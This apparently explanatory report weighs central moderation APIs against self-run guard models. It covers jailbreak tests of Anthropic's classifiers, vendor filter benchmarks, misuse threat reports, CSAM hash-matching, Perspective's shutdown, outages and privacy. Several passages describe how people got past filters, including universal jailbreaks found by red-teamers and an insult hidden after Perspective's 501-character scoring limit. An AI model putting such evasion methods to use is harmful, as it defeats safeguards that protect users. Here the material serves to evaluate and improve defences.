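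| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The three newer filters together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. This is reasonable evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The ranking among the newer filters is much less certain. Even at the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed only about four vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

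The probe partly solves the problem of the filter being weaker than the model, because it uses the model's own representation of the text. It also falls outside the theorem by Ball and colleagues, which applies to filters without that access. But a separate vendor's moderation API receives only the text, so only the company that runs the model, or an operator that has downloaded a model, can use a probe.

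These filters also cover a narrower range of content than a general moderation API. Most people never ask about making nerve gas, so a weapons filter can be strict without affecting many users. This would be harder with a hate speech filter because acceptable and unacceptable messages often share the same words.

### Why do fixed tests overstate protection?

An adaptive attacker responds to the filter and needs only one method that works, whereas a fixed test measures how the filter handles attacks that someone has already collected. If a filter blocks 95% of the attacks in a test, and an attacker tries 20 methods that each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64%.

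The first paper on Constitutional Classifiers contains both kinds of test, and readers can easily conflate their results. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product.

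A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The set included methods absent from the training data, which makes it a better test than most. But the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on an earlier version and never targeted this one. Anthropic also chose the thresholds partly by their performance on the jailbreak dataset, which would inflate the result if the tuning used the test items.

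When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a practical filter with the same two-classifier design, participants found four strategies that got answers to all eight of the new target questions, with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model. Finding one took 27 hours on average. The classifiers and questions weren't identical to those in the earlier tests, so the results don't establish how much the 95% figure overstated protection. But they show that a filter of this kind can do well on a fixed test set and still fail against people who have time to study it.

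The results of adaptive tests depend on who takes part. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak for the filter that ran a small exchange classifier and then a larger one, but outside experts with automated tools did, after substantial effort. Adaptive tests can also make a filter look worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the best-scoring attacks on their prototype produced long, rambling answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics to pass the automatic grading.

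### What does stricter filtering cost?

A filter that blocks more attacks usually blocks more harmless requests too. The later version of the first Constitutional Classifiers would have refused about 3,800 extra conversations in every million. The newest filter refuses about 500 requests in every million, presumably some of them rightly. False alarms mostly affect particular users. The earlier filter's were more common on chemistry questions, and the newer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

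Kumar and colleagues compared general-purpose filters on both attacks and harmless prompts. The table shows the average time per attack prompt and F1 scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better on every test. WildJailbreak is a public set of jailbreak prompts, and the "proven jailbreaks" had already worked on leading chatbots. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The last set contains popular ChatGPT prompts, many of which ask the chatbot to play a role.

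| Filter | WildJailbreak | Proven jailbreaks | PHTest (harmless) | Popular prompts (harmless) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.608 | 0.706 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.28 |
| Azure | 0.162 | 0.077 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.785 | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.20 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.998 | 0.42 |
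| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.895 | 0.949 | 0.821 | 0.972 | 1.86 |

Azure raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the attacks. Bedrock did well on attacks but badly on the popular prompts. If a filter allows a share r of the prompts in an entirely harmless set, its F1 score is 2r/(1 + r). Bedrock's score of 0.112 would therefore mean that it flagged about 94% of the popular prompts, probably because jailbreaks, like these prompts, often ask a chatbot to play a role.

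The Gemini results are the clearest evidence of a trade-off because only the instructions changed. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's scores on both sets of attacks but lowered them on both sets of harmless prompts. The share of PHTest prompts it flagged, calculated with the same formula, rose from about 7% to about 30%. Gemini also took more than four times as long.

The differences between vendors are harder to interpret. Low scores on attacks may partly reflect coverage, since neither OpenAI's nor Azure's harm categories include attempts to manipulate a model. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI and compiled the set of proven jailbreaks themselves. Enkrypt's filter was the fastest in the table and scored above 0.84 on all four sets, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that every gain in safety requires a trade-off. All the attack prompts were fixed in advance, so none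 of the filters faced an attacker who was adapting to it.

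## What can a central operator do that separate filters cannot?

An attacker who finds a way past one copy of a filter can usually use the same method against every other copy. But if one company runs the filter for everyone, it can fix the weakness for all its users. It may also notice connections between accounts, work with material that most developers cannot legally hold, and offer a filter to small companies that couldn't afford to run their own.

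### One update for every caller

Some kinds of harm are so rare that a small application receives very few examples. In OpenAI's traffic, threatening hate made up about 0.03% of randomly chosen messages. At that rate, a forum with 10,000 messages a month would receive about three examples, too few to train or even test a classifier. A central operator that handles 100 million messages a month would receive about 30,000. Pooling messages from many applications matters even more for new attacks. If a new phrasing appears in one message in a million, the forum has about a 1% chance of receiving it in a given month, while the central operator should receive about 100 examples.

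The company still has to find those examples and have people label them, but once it retrains the classifier, it can protect every application from the next call onwards. Operators who run a downloaded guard model each have to install the new version themselves, and their filters keep the old weakness until they do.

Anthropic has described an update of this kind. It studied 832 accounts, identified by automated safeguards and human investigators, that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they orchestrate an attack than for their technical skill. It then updated the classifiers built into Claude and extended its probes to cover behaviour from these cases. A company running its own filter would have had only its own cases to learn from. However,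 the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the number of banned accounts doesn't show how much abuse the update prevented.

Callers also depend on the central operator to keep its filter up to date. OpenAI's general moderation model has apparently not changed since September 2024, so a developer who has since installed a newer guard model may have a more current filter.

### Linking messages and accounts

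A company that keeps records of a student's account can detect that the student is requesting a forbidden essay in three harmless-looking parts, which a filter that checks one message at a time would miss. AI companies' threat reports contain several cases where the records mattered more than any single message.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas, including Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The people behind the accounts also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and polish work reports. A moderation API would have no reason to flag these requests, which an office worker might also make, but together with the accounts' other activity they helped to show how the operation worked.

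Other cases involved hacking and fraud. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose users wanted help with malware and with systems for controlling infected computers. Details of their activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions described by the security company Trellix, though this doesn't prove that the same people were responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts themselves and also used an automated chatbot.

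Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts in every case (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*).

Readers can't easily judge from these reports how well account monitoring works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 832 accounts, because one network may use many accounts. Neither total includes the abusers a company missed, and banned users may return. The OpenAI report describes a likely Russian influence operation that had done so.

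These investigations used chatbot account records, which a moderation API call may not provide. The sample request in OpenAI's *Moderation* includes an API key, which identifies the tutoring company but not the student. If the company sends three hostile messages for checking, OpenAI can't tell from the requests whether one student wrote all three.

OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends that developers using the company's language models attach a safety identifier, a fixed string that stands for one user, to requests that support it. A developer might make the string by hashing the user's email address, which converts it into a code that doesn't reveal the address. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one user of an application and tell the developer. The identifiers don't automatically link a person's accounts on different applications, because one company may hash an email address and another a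 username.

### Material that few people may hold

The case for centralisation is strongest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, and every viewing victimises the child again (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). An ordinary developer therefore can't collect examples to train or test a filter. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM and not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model.

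Shared hash lists are an older form of central filtering. An organisation such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting hotline, keeps perceptual hashes of images that experts have already identified as abuse. These hashes are strings of bits that change little when someone resizes or compresses an image. A platform computes the hash of each upload and compares it with the list, so it never needs to hold the original abuse images. In a simplified example with eight bits, 10110010 and 10110011 differ in one place, so a platform that tolerates one difference would treat them as a match. Tolerating more differences catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

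OpenAI uses one of these lists as a central filter. In a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said it checks image uploads across all its products against hashes from Take It Down, an NCMEC programme that helps people remove sexual images of themselves as minors. Customers can get an exemption only if they meet strict requirements.

Outsiders can't easily check what is on a hash list. The hash doesn't reveal what the picture shows, and in most countries they can't lawfully look at the original. If the list's owner added a harmless family photograph by mistake, or a political cartoon under government pressure, its hash would look like all the others. Human reviewers could spot either one when an upload matched it. A platform could also block only images that two organisations in different countries had listed, but it would then miss abuse images that only one of them had listed.

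Hash matching also can't recognise new images. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, which develops free safety software, names sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) and AI image generators as growing sources of these. Platforms need a classifier to find such images, and few organisations can train one.

With the right partner, a central operator can train a classifier on access-controlled material. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, NCMEC gave OpenAI a way to train and test its new CSAM classifier on such material from past cases. OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive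 images. Suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images, of which 100 show abuse. The new one would flag 520, of which about 100 show abuse, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19% and reviewers would check about 420 harmless images instead of 900. In a test by fal, which provides image generators to developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

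The classifier flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

These figures come from OpenAI's model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limits. Rodriguez and colleagues praise the company for publishing one, because providers of other CSAM classifiers haven't. Without those model cards, outsiders can't tell whether the other classifiers are fairer. The praise isn't fully independent, because one co-author, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected its software to the classifier for OpenAI's launch.

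### What does filtering cost a small developer?

A central operator can spread the cost of running a filter across many applications, which saves small ones the most. OpenAI's general moderation endpoint is free within rate limits. A guard model may also be free to download, but an application that runs its own has to pay for a computer, even when no messages arrive. Suppose a suitable machine costs $1 an hour, or about $730 a month. An application with 100,000 messages a month would pay about 0.7 cents per message. If the same machine could handle 10 million messages a month, shared among many applications, the cost would fall to less than a hundredth of a cent per message.

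A small guard model such as GLiGuard should need less hardware, but someone still has to install updates and deal with outages. For a company with two employees, the staff time may cost more than the machine. With a moderation API, the operator does this work.

An organisation that detects CSAM also needs trained reviewers, records of their decisions and a way to report to NCMEC. OpenAI approves organisations for its CSAM classifier only if they can review flagged images and report them. John Buckley, who heads OpenAI's public policy work on child safety, said the company won't provide the tool to individual developers who lack specialist training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*. Some small developers therefore can't use the classifier, even though it is free.

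ROOST writes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It blames this partly on a lack of affordable tools, but it supplies such tools and so has an interest in that explanation. Its free software, Coop, runs on an organisation's own machines and provides review queues, appeals and reporting to NCMEC. Coop can also send images to OpenAI's or Google's classifier. This lets an organisation use a central classifier while keeping control of its review process, though the organisation still has to train its reviewers.

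### Who is responsible when a filter fails?

If many applications use one filter, a single audit can find errors that affect all of them. Hartmann and colleagues tested only five services, but their findings mattered to every application that relied on those services. If each application had run its own modified filter, auditors would have had to test each one. Regulators and courts can also act more easily against one company than against many.

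*OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The lawsuits concern the chatbot, where OpenAI controls both the model and what users see. They don't show that anyone could hold OpenAI liable for a wrong score from its moderation endpoint.

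Responsibility for a moderation API is less clear because the vendor and the operator share the decision, so liability doesn't necessarily rest with the vendor alone. OpenAI makes developers responsible for ensuring that their users follow the law when using its services. If a vendor's classifier gave a student's suicidal message a score of 0.1 and the tutoring company ignored the message, a court might have to decide whether the classifier was defective or the company should have had another safeguard.

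Downloadable models are also easier to audit, because auditors can keep a fixed version and test it as often as they like. A vendor can change its API during an audit or limit the number of queries.

### Do these advantages require one filter for everyone?

Companies can share information about abusive users without sharing a filter. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp and later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, in which platforms exchange signals about child sexual exploitation.

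Even a very large provider needs signals from other companies. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding malicious users who appeared to rely on several AI models. Some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to help with phishing, and the Russian operation used it to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. A single moderation API would not reveal what these users did with a model that never called it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. However, if providers share a mistaken report, an innocent person could lose accounts on several services.

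Developers can pool data without all using the same filter. They could train different classifiers on the same collection, or each could use a different collection. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other material, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, to perform differently from OpenAI's. A few trusted organisations would still have to control access to CSAM images. Companies could pool ordinary messages more widely if they removed personal information, but they would also have to agree on labels or let each developer relabel the examples.

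A hosting company could reduce costs by running several guard models for many customers, each with its own rules, though someone would have to pay for the machines. Regulators could also require every filter provider, large or small, to publish error rates.

Fast updates are harder without central control. A guard model's developer could automatically update every copy, as antivirus companies do, but operators who accepted this would again depend on one developer's decisions. Operators could keep control by testing each update before installing it, but during testing their filters would remain vulnerable to the attacks the update was meant to stop.

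## What goes wrong when many applications depend on one provider?

When a provider shuts down a shared filter, every application that depends on it loses it. Jigsaw will switch off Perspective on 31 December 2026. At its reported peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as The New York Times and Vox Media had built it into their comment systems.

### The end of Perspective

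Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI is more capable, and because it wants to work on other problems. It considered requests for access and larger quotas until February 2026. It won't directly help users move to another service, though it notes that Perspective inspired various other tools.

A website can replace its calls to Perspective with a few lines of code, but it can't keep its old settings. Suppose a newspaper hides comments that score above 0.8 for toxicity. OpenAI's endpoint has no toxicity score, and the closest match is probably harassment. A comment that scored 0.8 for toxicity on Perspective might score 0.4 or 0.95 for harassment on OpenAI's endpoint. The easiest way to find an equivalent threshold is to run both filters on the same sample of comments, which the newspaper can do only while Perspective still works.

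The newspaper could avoid another shutdown by running the replacement on its own machines, but it might still depend on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann et al.) identifies Detoxify as the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition. It also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

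Researchers also need to be able to repeat old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 18 were critiques. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check these papers' scores by running the texts through Perspective again.

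Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to learn how Perspective would have scored others. The team also asks Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. Meta set a precedent for handing over a tool instead of closing it in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. A released copy of Perspective would gradually become outdated unless someone retrained it, but it would give users more time to find a replacement.

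Hartmann and colleagues argue that applications came to depend on Perspective partly because it was free. It was also fast and backed by Google, and no equivalent public service existed when its only funder left. They see the same conditions developing around OpenAI's endpoint, which is also free.

### Scores that change without notice

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without telling its users each time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them with offensive text. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When the team resubmitted the prompts in February 2023, the number scored as toxic (above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed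 from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. The paper reports a 49% reduction, a figure Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts give 46%.

An application with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 22% of these prompts in 2020 and 12% in 2023, with no change to its code. The effect on ordinary traffic would probably be smaller. The dataset takes equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges, so a much larger share of them scored close to 0.5 than would in a typical comment section.

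The lower scores may also have been more accurate. Slurs and coded language change, and a classifier that nobody retrains will gradually miss more of them. But an operator who doesn't know about an update has no reason to check whether the old threshold still works.

Retraining Perspective also changed the rankings of language models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, had used Perspective to rank 37 models from least to most toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text these models had already written, the share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. For OpenAI's text-curie-001, the share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th to 23rd. A Microsoft model stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because others overtook it. The best-placed models hardly moved. Lower down, many models were nearly tied, so small score changes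 had large effects on rank, and the old ranking had never been a strong guide to the differences between them.

OpenAI at least warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies based on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only one model name, under which the model may change, but they overlook the fixed version from September 2024.

But a fixed version is available only while the vendor runs it. OpenAI's older text classifier had one called text-moderation-007, and the names "latest" and "stable" both pointed to it. OpenAI announced its deprecation in April 2025 and ended access that October. toddviola posted the patch for the Drupal plug-in on 4 December, more than five weeks after the cut-off. A site still using the plug-in's old model had no working OpenAI filter during those weeks.

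Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it regularly. An application's operator could do the same with a few hundred labelled messages. If a threshold of 0.6 caught 90 of the sample's 100 harmful messages last month but only 70 this month, the operator could lower the threshold until it caught 90 again, then check how many harmless messages it now flags. Without such a sample, the operator might first learn of a change from a user's complaint.

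### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

Some researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for training other toxicity classifiers. Companies including Google and DeepMind used Perspective to remove text from their language models' training data. Researchers then used it to grade the finished models. When the same tool is used for all of these tasks, a model can score well because of the tool's mistakes.

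In Jigsaw's early tests, for example, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". If a developer filters training text with Perspective and removes many harmless sentences like this one, the resulting model will have fewer examples of ordinary writing about being gay, so it may avoid the subject or handle it awkwardly. If Perspective is also used to grade the model, avoiding the word "gay" will improve its toxicity score. Another developer who kept those sentences could get a worse grade for a model that writes about gay people more naturally.

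Abuse can go unnoticed in the same way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 on Perspective, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A filter that relied on these scores would leave the Hindi word in a model's training text. If the model later used the word, Perspective would miss it again.

Human labels can break this cycle, because people don't necessarily make the same mistakes as Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels wherever possible and keeping any grading tool independent of the systems it grades. They support each step of their argument with published examples, but they haven't measured how much worse the whole cycle made any model. They also point out that Jigsaw published unusually detailed information about Perspective. Critics may have found more faults in it than in its competitors simply because they could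 study it more closely.

### What happens when the filter stops answering?

Calls to OpenAI's moderation endpoint failed more often than usual for about 36 hours on 1 and 2 November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025). The company classed this as a partial outage and didn't publish the share of calls that failed. Other incidents have been shorter, such as the 90-minute one on 6 June described in OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025). Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) records more errors and delays on 23 April 2026, which OpenAI added capacity to fix.

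A provider's update can also disrupt service. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, developers reported sudden rate limits and server errors after OpenAI deployed its new moderation model.

Each application then either lets content through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). The table compares the two for an imaginary application that receives 12,000 messages during a 36-hour outage in which every call fails. In this example, 0.5% of the messages are harmful, and the filter normally has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

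| | Harmful messages shown | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter working | 6 | 119 |
| Filter down, fail open | 60 | 0 |
| Filter down, fail closed | 0 | 11,940 |

Failing closed blocks 199 harmless messages for every harmful one it stops. That would usually be too many for a games forum. One bad answer from a chatbot for teenagers in distress could do serious damage, but silence could also hurt someone who needs help. Its operator might therefore replace the chatbot's answers with a crisis line's number until the filter recovers.

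Developers don't always choose what their application does when a safety filter fails. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* said that Azure OpenAI Service was designed to return the model's answer unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow, with an error message in a separate field. The response still carried the standard code for a successful request, so an application that checked only the code would have displayed the answer. *Guardrails Error omni-mod-internal-t returns 503 Service Unavailable* contains a report of the opposite problem, from a developer using OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for connecting AI steps into a workflow. After trouble with the moderation step, the developer deleted and recreated it, but the whole workflow then failed with an error.

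A small operator that ran its own guard model wouldn't necessarily have less downtime. Thirty-six hours is about 0.4% of a year, and a single server with nobody on call at weekends could easily be down for longer. But separate servers would usually fail at different times, whereas an outage at a central filter affects every application that depends on it at once. Attackers can also check the vendor's public status page to see when to try applications that fail open.

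A filter outage leaves fewer chatbot answers unchecked if the chatbot fails too. Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026) lists many OpenAI services that had trouble on 5 March, including moderation and text generation. An application that used OpenAI for both would have had fewer answers to check, but a forum that used it only to check users' posts would have received as many posts as usual.

Forums can hold new posts during an outage and check them when the service returns. A live conversation can't wait 36 hours, so its operator could keep a small guard model ready as a backup, though it may be less accurate than the usual filter.

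### The same mistake in every application

Researchers who study hiring and lending call a related problem algorithmic monoculture. If several employers use the same model to screen applicants, the same mistake can lead all of them to reject a good candidate. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) credit Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the problem. In the 2021 paper, a shared scoring rule could look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

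Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation, the extent to which separate systems shut out the same people. Suppose two websites each wrongly block ten of the same 100 users. If the websites use the same filter and settings, the same ten people may lose access to both. If they use very different filters, up to 20 people may lose access to one website each, but they can still use the other. Each website makes ten mistakes in both cases, so neither website's accuracy figure would reveal the difference. According to Cohen and colleagues, the work by Bommasani and colleagues supports the idea that shared components, such as a pretrained model, make this overlap more likely.

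Giving each website its own model may not help if all the models learn from the same data. Suppose that one message in 10,000 uses a particular dialect. The chance that a random training set of N messages contains no examples of it is

(1 − 0.0001)^N

The chance that the dialect is missing from the dataset is about 37% for 10,000 messages and 0.7% for 50,000. Each tenfold reduction in this risk takes about 23,000 more messages. If the dialect is missing, every classifier trained on that dataset lacks the evidence to treat it correctly. Cohen and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, in the worst case, developers can reduce this kind of shared failure only by collecting more data. If the mistakes come instead from random choices during training, retraining on the same messages can help, provided the training method is stable enough.

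Some of this clearly applies to moderation. Applications that send the same text to the same version of a classifier should get essentially the same score, and the audits described earlier found that errors affect some groups more than others. A hidden fault also affects every application that uses the classifier. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention this limit. On any site that sent whole comments to Perspective, a user could keep an insult from being scored by putting it after 501 characters of polite text.

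It is less certain how often one filter shuts the same person out everywhere. Cohen and colleagues' examples include loans, jobs and concert tickets, where each firm decides whether to make a person an offer. A moderation API classifies messages rather than people, so a user whose post is removed may be able to reword it. Applications also set their own thresholds, so one site may remove a remark that another leaves up. Researchers would have to follow the same users across several applications to measure the overlap, but the audits tested collections of text.

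Missed abuse may be the more serious case. The target of a coded insult can't reword it, and moving to another site won't help if that site relies on the same classifier.

### One company's definition of harm

The vendor also decides what the scores measure. OpenAI's definition of hate doesn't list body size, whereas Microsoft's did in October 2024. An insult about someone's weight could therefore count as hate on a site that uses Microsoft's filter and only as harassment on a site that uses OpenAI's. Both definitions are reasonable, but someone who runs a fitness forum may have good reasons to prefer one. They can't edit the vendor's definition to match.

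Even the published definition may not match what the classifier learned. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's instructions to annotators required only one of these conditions, so a comment could count as toxic for rudeness alone. A rude joke that was unlikely to drive anyone away would be acceptable under the public definition but toxic under the instructions. A newspaper that relied on the public definition might have removed more comments than it intended.

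Jigsaw's assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also questionable. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on them. Some people may leave because of abuse while others stay to watch the argument. A single score can't describe both reactions, yet every site that used Perspective received scores based on Jigsaw's assumption.

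The vendor has more power when the filter is built into a model service. In October 2024, all Azure OpenAI customers could adjust how strictly the filters blocked content, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. That rule stopped careless developers from removing a safeguard, but a company making software for crime novelists might also have had to ask Microsoft for permission.

A vendor could also change its definition of harmful content without telling anyone, on its own initiative or under government pressure. The only sign operators would see is a change in some scores, and Perspective's history suggests that many would miss it.

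### Where do the messages go?

An application has to send every message it checks to the vendor, and nearly all of them are harmless. The tutoring company would give OpenAI its students' questions, along with anything the students mentioned about illness, family or money. It could remove names and addresses first, but including earlier messages, which may help the filter judge the latest one, would reveal more about the student. Hartmann and colleagues raise the same conflict between accuracy and privacy for any successor to Perspective.

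As of November 2026, OpenAI says it doesn't use text sent to its moderation endpoint for training or retain it after the request. Its data terms include a general statement that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for all API features, but the table of individual endpoints lists no such retention for moderation.

Calls that generate text have different terms. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of these calls, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. The terms have no separate rule for moderation scores requested within such a call, so the rules for generated text presumably apply. Checking students' messages with OpenAI sends them to a second company only if the tutoring company's chatbot uses another company's model.

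Legal action can also interfere with a vendor's promises about data retention. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked a court to make it keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI called the demand an overreach. It told API customers that the demand affected their data unless they had a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request.

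Keeping no records makes some misuse harder to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over several requests, and expects the decision to be unpopular with customers.

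OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, is meant to monitor activity across interactions without ending zero retention. It requires customers to provide storage they control. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for certain models, after written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may review content its classifiers flag. These arrangements apply to the language models, not the standalone moderation endpoint.

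The endpoint's privacy terms also weaken the argument that a central filter can learn from everyone's traffic, because OpenAI can't label examples from messages it doesn't keep. It has to find examples elsewhere, such as in data that customers have agreed to share. The tutoring company gets more privacy, but if its students encounter a new kind of abuse, OpenAI won't automatically learn from it and improve the filter for other customers.

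## What are the decentralised alternatives?

The tutoring company could avoid sending its students' messages to a filter vendor by running a guard model on its own machines. A social network can let communities or individual users choose their filters. In a system of several AI models, each model can screen its own traffic. Someone still has to write the rules, train the classifier and run it, and decentralising one of these jobs often leaves the others with a few large companies.

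### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most guard models are language models trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. Choi and colleagues note that Meta made the first Llama Guard from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The operator's software gives the model a message or conversation, and the model outputs a verdict as text. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and Google's ShieldGemma outputs yes or no. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content that only some policies forbid.

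A language model gives every possible next word a raw score before it writes one. The operator can therefore turn a verdict into a probability by comparing the raw scores of the two answers:

p(unsafe) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a is the raw score for "unsafe" and b is the raw score for "safe". If a is 2 and b is 0, the probability is about 88%. The operator can set a threshold on this number, as with a moderation API, and the usual choice of 0.5 may be a poor one. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 scores at thresholds of around 0.1.

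Newer guard models do more than classify text. *Opir* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 2 moderates images and that IBM's Granite Guardian can also check whether an answer agrees with its source material. One 2025 version of Granite Guardian lets the operator choose whether it reasons before giving a verdict (*AprielGuard*, 2025). *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, as a model that explains its verdicts and accepts the operator's own risk categories.

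GLiGuard, the small model from the earlier discussion of attackers, scores labels rather than generating text. The operator's software puts the possible labels into the input next to the message, and GLiGuard scores them all at once, so a single pass can cover a safety verdict, 14 harm categories and 11 types of jailbreak. By default, it flags content if either the safety verdict or a harm category indicates a problem. Zaratiana and colleagues found that adding the harm categories raised the average F1 score on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. On OpenAI's public test set, however, the extra flags lowered the F1 score from 73.0 to 69.0.

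The table shows their results on five sets of prompts and four sets of answers. The last column gives the time needed to check a 64-token text (roughly 50 words) on one powerful graphics processor. The team timed only some of the models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Built on | Prompts (F1) | Answers (F1) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
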